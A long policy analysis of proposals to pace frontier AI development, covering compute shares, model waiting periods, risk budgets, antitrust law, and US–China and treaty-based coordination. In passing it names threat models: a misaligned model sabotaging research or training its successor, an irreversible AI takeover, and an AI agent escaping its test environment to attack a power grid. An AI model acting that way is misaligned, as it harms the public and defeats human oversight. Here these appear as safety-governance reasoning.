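AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that the US government limit capabilities research by reserving most of each company's compute for other purposes. A company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. If it had a million H100-equivalents, it would then have 50,000 left for making its models more capable. Reserving 100 percent for customers would amount to a pause.

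Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since many projects are both. The proposal would therefore make companies publish the code and results of work done in the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the publication rules work.

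Auditors would need access to each company's systems to check that customer compute serves customers. A company could otherwise have an outside firm use its models to generate training data, then buy that data. The proposal would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data.

One government could impose these shares on every developer in its territory. A company is unlikely to adopt them alone, because it would give up most of its research while its rivals kept theirs.

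A limit set as a fixed share of compute also allows more research as companies acquire more chips. If a company now uses half its compute for research, a 5 percent limit cuts its research compute tenfold. But if its total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, like the world's supply in Kumar and Manning's forecast, then in about 20 months 5 percent of the total will equal the amount it now uses for research.

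*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software tasks that AI can complete as growing at a rate proportional to the growth of research compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length. In this model, a one-off cut leaves both growth rates unchanged once research has adjusted. The tenfold cut would therefore put a company about 20 months behind its earlier path, but the gap would not widen after that. Slowing the growth of compute would increase the delay every year.

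Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than human or AI labour, limits research. This rules out runaway progress from AI systems doing research on a fixed supply of chips, which worries many supporters of pacing. Their evidence also comes from only two families of models.

### Making new models wait

A waiting period would stop a company from using a new model for AI research until a set time after training it. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested nine months. In his November essay, Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

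The wait would postpone the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. It would also let the public use a model before the company used it to help build the next one, so outsiders would see new capabilities earlier relative to the company's own progress. As with IFP's thresholds, sceptics of runaway progress have little reason to object, because the rule would hold companies back very little if AI doesn't speed up research much.

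A company can impose a wait on itself, as Anthropic has, but the frontier slows only if every leading developer waits. Auditors would have to decide whether each use of a model counts as AI research. Fixing a customer's database clearly doesn't, but fixing the code that runs training experiments probably does. A company could also evade the rule by sending the work to an exempt start-up and buying the results.

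### How much time these measures gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimates for the two waiting periods. All come from wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

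The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimates for the shorter wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

Anthropic's six-week training delay does much less. In the model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can keep improving their methods during those six weeks, and the delayed training run benefits from their work. A wait, by contrast, slows the research itself, because researchers have to work with an older AI model.

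Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately and extended the analysis to superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delay exceeds the wait because it accumulates over successive AI models, each of which starts contributing to its successor late. The delay is limited because research continues during each wait with an AI model that is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the same model, so their agreement doesn't show that the model is right.

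Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the wait he now proposes would gain about four months. The difference matters more if AI research will soon be automated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. On that forecast, a two-month delay might not postpone this to 2028.

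### Early limits and late limits

Fixing the share of compute that goes to AI research causes most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak. Suppose that at full speed AI would take 12 months to fully automate AI research and another 3 to surpass human experts at nearly everything. If a cut in research compute makes both stages take four times as long, it adds 36 months to the first stage and only 9 to the second.

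A waiting period, by contrast, restricts research most when progress is fastest. If models become twice as useful for research every year, a new model is 1.7 times as useful as a nine-month-old one, and the waiting period makes little difference. If they become twice as useful every month, a new model is about 500 times as useful.

The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late in AI development, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. One argument for taking some of it earlier is that, while AI companies are still easy to steal from, spending longer at lower capability levels limits what thieves can get. Another is that a limit that only matters later has no effect if a government abandons it first.

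California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, would both cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research and delay the use of new models in that research, starting in April 2027. It doesn't yet set the share or the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and think that, quite optimistically, it might gain about a year.

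Their main concern is that SB 27 exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, a new model just under that limit could match a nine-month-old model trained with 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 60-fold a year, the fastest published estimate, it could match one trained with about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could then avoid the wait by using new, small models for its research. The bill also wouldn't require independent checks of companies' compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

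### Sharing a risk budget

Pacing is meant to control the chance of a disaster, and compute and waiting time are only rough proxies for it. The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits that chance directly. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate how much risk a company's plans would create over the coming period. The government would combine the estimates and forbid the company from exceeding a set level of risk. Companies could then move quickly when they had strong evidence of safety, and would benefit from using slower but safer methods.

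In the Project's example, a limit might reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, this risk comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month. Gan took the 75 percent risk at full speed from the same example.

If three companies each independently run a 1 percent risk a month, their combined risk is about 3 percent a month. With more companies, either each is allowed less risk or the total rises.

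| Companies | Monthly limit for each that keeps the total at 3% | Total monthly risk if each may still run 1% | Time until the risk adds up to 40% at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 17 months |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5% | 10 months |
| 10 | 0.3% | 10% | 5 months |
| 20 | 0.15% | 18% | 2.5 months |

Ten companies would therefore each have to stay below 0.3 percent. The original three would have to cut their risk by 70 percent because seven others had arrived. They would probably argue that a newcomer with weaker models needs less than an equal share, and the newcomers could reply that a smaller allowance would stop them from ever catching up. The assessors' task would also get harder. There has been no AI takeover to calibrate estimates against, so probably nobody could tell a 0.3 percent risk from a 1 percent one.

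A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk if slower progress makes the dangerous period longer. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 30 months would together have a 60 percent chance of disaster. To keep the combined risk at 40 percent over that time, each would need a limit of about 0.57 percent a month.

Even a 1 percent chance of an accident that could cause human extinction is an extraordinary risk to permit. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour.

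Risk limits require the most trust. Companies must show assessors their plans, and everyone must accept the assessors' judgement on questions that have no agreed answer. A government could also use a biased assessment to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a uniform limit on compute. In August, the AI Futures Project described risk limits as its best guess at the ideal system. By December, as Lifland explains, it preferred limits on research compute for the time being.

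### Could China catch up?

Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by the length of US companies' lead over China. If they slowed more than that, he thinks, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models and methods. Slowing US development therefore also slows Chinese development.

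The measures proposed so far would use only part of that year. In the Project's model, a 60-to-90-day wait delays the US companies by roughly two to five months, while Anthropic's training delay uses almost none of the year. The objection is stronger against a long domestic pause, and it would grow stronger against every measure if Chinese developers learned to advance without American models to copy.

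Speed doesn't guarantee a lead either. The AI Futures Project argues that US companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, so if they race, China might steal a very powerful model soon after an American company trains it. Taking time to improve security could leave the United States further ahead at the most dangerous stage.

Still, Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, US companies would resume research, but move as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

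*AI 2040: Plan A*, an earlier AI Futures Project scenario, has countries agree to slow down together before the United States seriously regulates its own companies. In the Project's summary, all AI research becomes public, which makes cheating easier to spot and reduces the reward for capabilities research. Modified data centres can run existing models but not train new ones. The Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades, compared with about a year at most from domestic limits. Such an agreement would need stronger verification and the consent of at least one more government. If countries wanted to stop quickly without preparing first, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

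### What happens when the limits end

Another objection is that pacing stores up progress and then releases it all at once. Companies would keep buying chips and having ideas while a limit was in force, creating what people in the field call an overhang. The AI Futures Project compares the unused compute to dry tinder. If the supply of AI compute grew 4.1-fold a year, developers could have 17 times as much after two years, ready to use as soon as the limit ended. A sudden jump would leave researchers little chance to learn from models of intermediate strength.

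Anthropic's training delay is a small example. A six-week delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days has lost about 94 percent of its effect, largely because research continued during the delay. Limits on research itself would mean fewer new methods accumulate, but chips would still accumulate.

A government can reduce the jump by relaxing a limit gradually, for example by raising the research share from 5 to 50 percent over a year. This works when the government chooses to end the limit, but not when an international agreement collapses and each side races to use its chips before the other does. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to the chips meant to deter either side from starting such a race. The Project considers this less necessary for domestic pacing, because domestic limits would probably not last long enough to build up so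 much unused compute.

An overhang makes a delay less valuable, but not necessarily harmful. If companies and governments have used the time to improve security and alignment, a faster final stage may still be safer than reaching the same capabilities earlier and unprepared. A long limit that ended abruptly after little safety progress would be much harder to defend.

### Companies policing themselves

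Anthropic chose when and for how long to delay its training run, and which evaluators to admit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that such arrangements fail without state enforcement. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them inside banks and the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill are closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

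Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, many will eventually apply to work for the company they are supposed to check. If they earn as much as its employees, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He quotes another critic who says that METR, the most likely evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

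The record so far partly supports both sides. METR said in a November 2026 review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, so an evaluator can criticise the company it works with. But Anthropic had redacted from a related assessment most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want governments to require embedded evaluators, which would answer much of Karpf's objection. Karpf remains suspicious because Amodei's proposals would require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. That is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it doesn't make the practices worthless. A regulator could choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to every developer, so that no company could fire the evaluators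 assigned to it.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their allegation that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, potentially harming paid subscribers. The consumers want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

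The antitrust case relies almost entirely on what executives said in public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a waiver from competition law. Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use these remarks to argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

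The lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing the pace of AI development with rivals, even though the court has not ruled and public agreement with an essay is much less binding than a contract to slow down.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

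Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to spend less on research save money, and if they also keep newcomers out, they can protect their profits for longer. A pact covering every leading developer would slow the frontier most effectively, but it would also look most like a cartel.

Companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight. A company that decides on its own to delay its model or give evaluators access has made no agreement with a competitor. Sharing warnings about security flaws is much easier to defend than a joint cap on research, which is meant to slow improvement in every member's products.

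Legislation is the safest way to impose such a cap. If a law set the same compute share or waiting period for every developer, the companies would be obeying the state instead of making a private deal. The law would also bind developers that had refused to join a voluntary pact, and it would let people who don't profit from the delay decide how long it lasts. But a national law applies only to developers under one government's authority.

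## Agreements between states

Limiting AI developers in more than one country requires an agreement between governments. Governments have held four global AI summits since 2023, and each ended in a legally non-binding declaration. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

### Four summit declarations

| Summit | Countries that signed | Leading AI states that didn't | What the signatories promised |
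|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | None | To study severe risks together and meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 | China | To work out shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | United States, Britain | To make AI inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | None | To support voluntary schemes that spread AI's benefits |

These counts leave out the EU and other international bodies. At Bletchley Park in England, governments including those of the United States and China recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They left each country to choose its own policies.

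The Seoul summit went furthest on safety. Ministers from 27 countries agreed to define levels of risk that would be unacceptable without safeguards, such as a model giving real help to someone trying to acquire a biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but it ended without any agreed thresholds. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, which gave the institutes a way to compare testing methods.

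Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and avoided hard questions about national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, even though its chief delegate said there that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

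The summit agreement with the most countries had the vaguest safety content. But four summits are a small sample, and Seoul's ministers promised more than Bletchley's signatories with almost the same number of countries. Hosts also set the agenda. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted poorer countries to get access to AI. The change of American president in January 2025 explains the United States' refusal to sign in Paris better than the number of countries does.

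In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht gives the number of interested governments a larger role, arguing that Britain could keep the summits focused on safety only while few other governments cared about AI. Once more governments took an interest, they stopped following the British agenda, and France then dropped it.

Negotiators weakened the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, to widen its appeal. To accommodate countries such as the United States, they exempted national security and let each state choose how to deal with private companies. The second concession was large because private companies build almost all frontier models.

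### Why states may leave the most valuable treaties

A treaty with strong terms can also fail by losing the states it needs. No world government can make states join a treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that this requirement can severely limit cooperation.

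A simplified version of Barrett's model has N identical states. A state that restrains its AI developers loses c, and every state, including that one, gains b. If b is less than c, no state restrains its developers on its own. If Nb is more than c, every state would be better off if all of them restrained their developers than if none did.

Members of a treaty choose whatever is best for them as a group. With k members, one member's restraint is worth kb to the group, so the members practise restraint only if

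kb ≥ c, or k ≥ c/b.

The stable size of the treaty is the smallest whole number that meets this condition. Suppose c is 10 and b is 3, which makes the stable size four. If one of the four members leaves, each remaining member's restraint is worth only 9 to the group, less than its cost of 10. The other three therefore stop restraining themselves, and the state that left is worse off than if it had stayed. A fifth member would gain by leaving, because the other four would continue their restraint and it would save 10 while losing only 3.

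The table shows what happens with 20 states and a cost of 10 each. The gains are totals for all 20.

| Value of one state's restraint to each state (b) | Gain if all 20 take part | Members of the stable treaty | Gain from that treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 17 | 34 |
| 1.2 | 280 | 9 | 126 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 200 |
| 6 | 2,200 | 2 | 220 |

As cooperation becomes more valuable, the treaty shrinks from 17 members to two, and the share of the possible gain it achieves falls from 85 to 10 percent. When restraint is very valuable, even a few remaining members prefer to keep restraining themselves, so the others can leave without fear of retaliation.

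More states make the problem worse. If b stays at 3 and the number of states doubles to 40, the stable treaty still has four members, so its coverage falls from a fifth of the states to a tenth.

The model assumes that each state's restraint adds to the total, so it doesn't describe weakest-link measures, which a single unwilling state can defeat. It also leaves out the race between states to develop AI. A state that stays outside an AI treaty might overtake the members as well as benefiting from their restraint, so staying out could be even more tempting. But real states are far from identical, and two states with most of the world's frontier developers could achieve much more together than the table's bottom row suggests.

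### Penalties, payments and minimum membership

A treaty can avoid this result by changing what states gain from staying out. One way is for members to restrict trade with non-members. Suppose b is 3 and each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.5. Before counting trade, joining has a net cost of 7, so a state gains by joining only if at least 15 others belong. If all 20 states belong, one that left would save 7 but lose 9.5 in trade, so everyone stays. With four members, outsiders lose 2 and stay out. The restrictions therefore work only once the treaty is large.

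The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in those chemicals with non-members. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to it. Access to AI chips could give countries a similar reason to join an AI agreement, since the United States and its allies control most of the supply.

Threatening to withhold chips would work much less well against China, which already can't buy the best ones. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also noted a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 chip. The United States could instead offer to relax its export controls in return for Chinese restraint. But the administration is tightening them, and Amodei favours coordinating with China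 on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to join an agreement.

Members can also pay others to join. In the treaty with four members, a fifth state's restraint would be worth 12 to the existing members and cost the fifth state 7. The four could pay it 8, and all five would be better off. But each of the four would rather receive money than pay it, so they have to commit themselves firmly. Rich countries paid poorer ones to join the Montreal Protocol through a fund that covered substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In an AI agreement, the payment could be access to frontier models or computing power.

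A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty's obligations until enough states have joined. If such a clause made the 20-state treaty lapse whenever a member left, each state would lose 50 by leaving, so all would stay. The weakness is that after one departure the other 19 could still gain 47 each by continuing the treaty, and every state knows they might drop the clause.

Clauses that delay a treaty until particular states ratify it can give each of those states a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. An AI treaty that took effect once the United States and China had both ratified it would protect each from being bound alone. If it also required ratification by every country with a large data centre, it could easily be delayed as long as the test ban treaty has been.

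### Two states or all of them

The case for starting with the United States and China is that they have most of the capability. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) estimate that the two countries spend more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Leicht argues that most agreements would be a farce without the United States. A Chinese proposal without American backing would also probably fail, because other countries fear losing access to American chips and models.

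Two states can agree faster than 190, and speed matters because governments keep changing their views of what AI is. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical product regulation. When AI became politically important, heads of government reopened agreements their officials had already made, and the law nearly failed. Treaty negotiations that started with deepfakes and ended with military advantage would face the same problem repeatedly.

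But verification remains an obstacle even between two states, because both governments now treat model weights and training methods as strategic secrets. Leicht compares this verification to disarmament rather than to ordinary technical standards, which rarely expose secrets.

A deal between two states also wouldn't stop a developer in a third, such as France or the United Arab Emirates, from publishing a dangerous model. Countries with no say in the rules might see the deal as an attempt to keep them from catching up.

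Universal bodies have broader legitimacy but far less power. In 2025 the UN set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all its members. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the UN generally can't override national governments on technology and lacks the speed and technical staff to keep up.

Those are good reasons not to ask the UN to police training runs, but weaker reasons not to use it to share evidence or train officials. The World Internet Conference found that most of the countries it assessed were better prepared institutionally than they were to test models or verify compliance. Governments that can't test models can do little to enforce a treaty on them. Incident warnings also need to cover many countries, since an attack can begin in any of them.

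A small group of states can combine the two approaches by writing the rules and then letting any state join. This makes the agreement less legitimate at first, but produces a text that the most capable states will accept.

### Washington and Beijing since September 2026

Contact between the United States and China on AI grew out of trade talks. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials from the two countries met in New York before President Xi Jinping's state visit of 23 to 25 September and discussed sharing information about risks and giving each other early warnings.

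The visit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. The United States and China did announce a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

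A week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the September agreement was less specific. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert.

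At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, Trump accepted that AI had "some bad elements" needing careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) draws on White House pool reports in which he opposes "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report (2026) has "globalist regulation". The first wording would cover strong domestic laws as well as international ones, while the second would mainly cover international ones. Either position would make a binding treaty harder to reach. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

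The following day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first described this as covering "any military decisions" and then limited it to major operations. The promise extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise would be very hard to verify, because nobody watching a missile strike can tell whether an officer weighed the decision or merely approved a program's recommendation.

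Neither promise slows AI development, and the two countries continue to compete. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its limits on chips and remote computing. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

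The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the countries have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. If the threshold is too high, warnings will come too late, but if it is too low, each government will have to reveal many embarrassing failures at its own companies and may stop reporting them.

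Such a channel becomes more useful as AI becomes more capable, because escaped agents can do more damage. Like warnings shared between companies, it is useful even if others don't take part. The United States and China could also use it to discuss an attack by a third country's model. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests that cooperation could start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

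### The nuclear comparison

In 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. It now has about 190 parties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on limits to nuclear exports, has grown from seven governments in 1975 to 48.

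Kennedy's prediction about the spread of nuclear weapons was a warning rather than a careful forecast, and many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would never have built a bomb. The growth in membership therefore overstates what the treaty achieved. Countries that began weapons programmes and then gave them up are better evidence. South Korea and Taiwan gave theirs up under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection.

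Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had serious failures. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Israel never joined, and Pakistan's A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to several countries.

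The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived the growth in its membership partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had settled most of the text first. They submitted identical drafts in 1967, and later members accepted the existing rules. Both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states, even as they added to their own arsenals. In return, they offered members without weapons help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Many of these members also had an ally's nuclear protection.

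Agreement can become harder as a group of states grows. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so each new member gains a veto, and China has used its veto to keep India out.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium, in a roughly fixed amount per bomb | Advanced chips, in a number that falls each year for a given capability |
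| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing |
| Civilian use | A country can have reactors without bombs | One model can serve both customers and attackers |
| Inspection | International inspectors measure material at declared sites | No international inspectorate |
| Protection for those who abstain | Alliances with nuclear states | No equivalent guarantee |

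AI is easier to govern than nuclear technology in one respect, because a few companies control the supply of the best chips. But the most important difference is probably that AI models can be copied. Governments had time to learn from nuclear failures because each one added at most one nuclear state. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's test and strengthened inspections after discovering Iraq's programme. Publishing a dangerous model's weights gives many actors access to it at once.

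Leicht instead prefers the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It dealt with one danger from one country, China and Russia supported it, and Leicht considers it far more effective than many broader efforts. That is hard to accept, because the deal depended on inspectors and legal duties that the broader treaty had created decades earlier. The United States abandoned the deal after three years.

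### Agreement after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can produce binding rules, because the main players currently gain more by avoiding them. The United States and China put national advantage first. Britain and the EU have moved from regulation towards competitiveness, and many developing countries care more about access to AI than about restricting it. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, for instance after AI failures freeze financial markets or a company loses control of a system. A crisis leaves leaders less time to delay and makes it harder for opponents to block a deal.

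Barrett's model suggests that a crisis can shrink the stable treaty by convincing states that restraint is more valuable. This raises b, and a higher b reduces the treaty's membership as long as b stays below c. In the table, doubling b from 3 to 6 cuts the membership from four to two. Fear by itself may just make every state more eager for the others to act. The crisis solves the problem only if it makes restraint worth its cost to each state even if it acts alone, or if it makes governments willing to impose penalties they had previously rejected.

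The historical record is mixed as well. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks led governments to strengthen their cyber authorities, but COVID-19 produced a disjointed response despite the enormous harm it caused. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises haven't reliably produced good governance. Leicht also expects agreements to follow shocks, and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. Leaders who wanted to punish Germany sidelined expert advice, and the settlement helped destabilise Europe.

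States have reached some agreements before the worst harm occurred. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, without waiting for a surge in skin cancer. The US–China incident channel also came about without a catastrophe, only months after Chatham House described global discussions as at a standstill. The channel does not require either country to restrain its developers, so it fits the paper's argument that limited cooperation is possible in narrow areas.

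Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for irreversible dangers. For such dangers, the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down. A crisis could also divide rivals if each blamed the other.

Leicht, like Wilkinson and colleagues, wants negotiators to prepare modular agreements now, so that leaders can quickly adopt the useful parts in an emergency. Negotiators can keep a draft until it is needed, but training inspectors and developing measuring methods takes years. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, eleven years before they signed the treaty that gave its inspectors their main job.

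## How long the option of restraint lasts

Some limits on AI may become impossible before governments have trained inspectors and developed ways to monitor AI. The governance window for a measure is the period in which governments can still set it up in time to work. A point of no return is an event after which they can no longer make it work. In "The Closing Window", Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain frontier AI, even if they all came to want restraint.

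### The treaty governments might want

The test case is a draft treaty that Barnett helped to write. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set it out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and believe developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe.

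The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, but developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to any of them.

Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. At the typical training speed of 40 percent of peak, 16 H100s take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore evade the approval rule within weeks but would take years to break the ban.

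Limiting compute isn't enough while training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 after two and a half years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps developers evade inspection. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

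The United States and China would run the treaty together, each with a veto. Penalties would start with sanctions and could extend to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist. They describe six stages that might lead to it. The second includes secure communication between American and Chinese officials, which the incident channel announced in September 2026 partly provides. The training ban would begin in the fourth stage.

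Barnett's argument also applies to milder measures. A government that only wanted to slow AI development, or require certain safety methods, would still need to know where the chips are and how they are being used.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes fifteen pathways, in four groups, by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each pathway would be to reverse.

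| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't find existing chips; they can't track new production | Owners defeat chip monitoring |
| Training threshold | Algorithmic progress; new methods or more reasoning at run time | Distributed training; research limits fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; someone releases one; a model that can survive on its own gets out | | |
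| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of punishment aren't credible |

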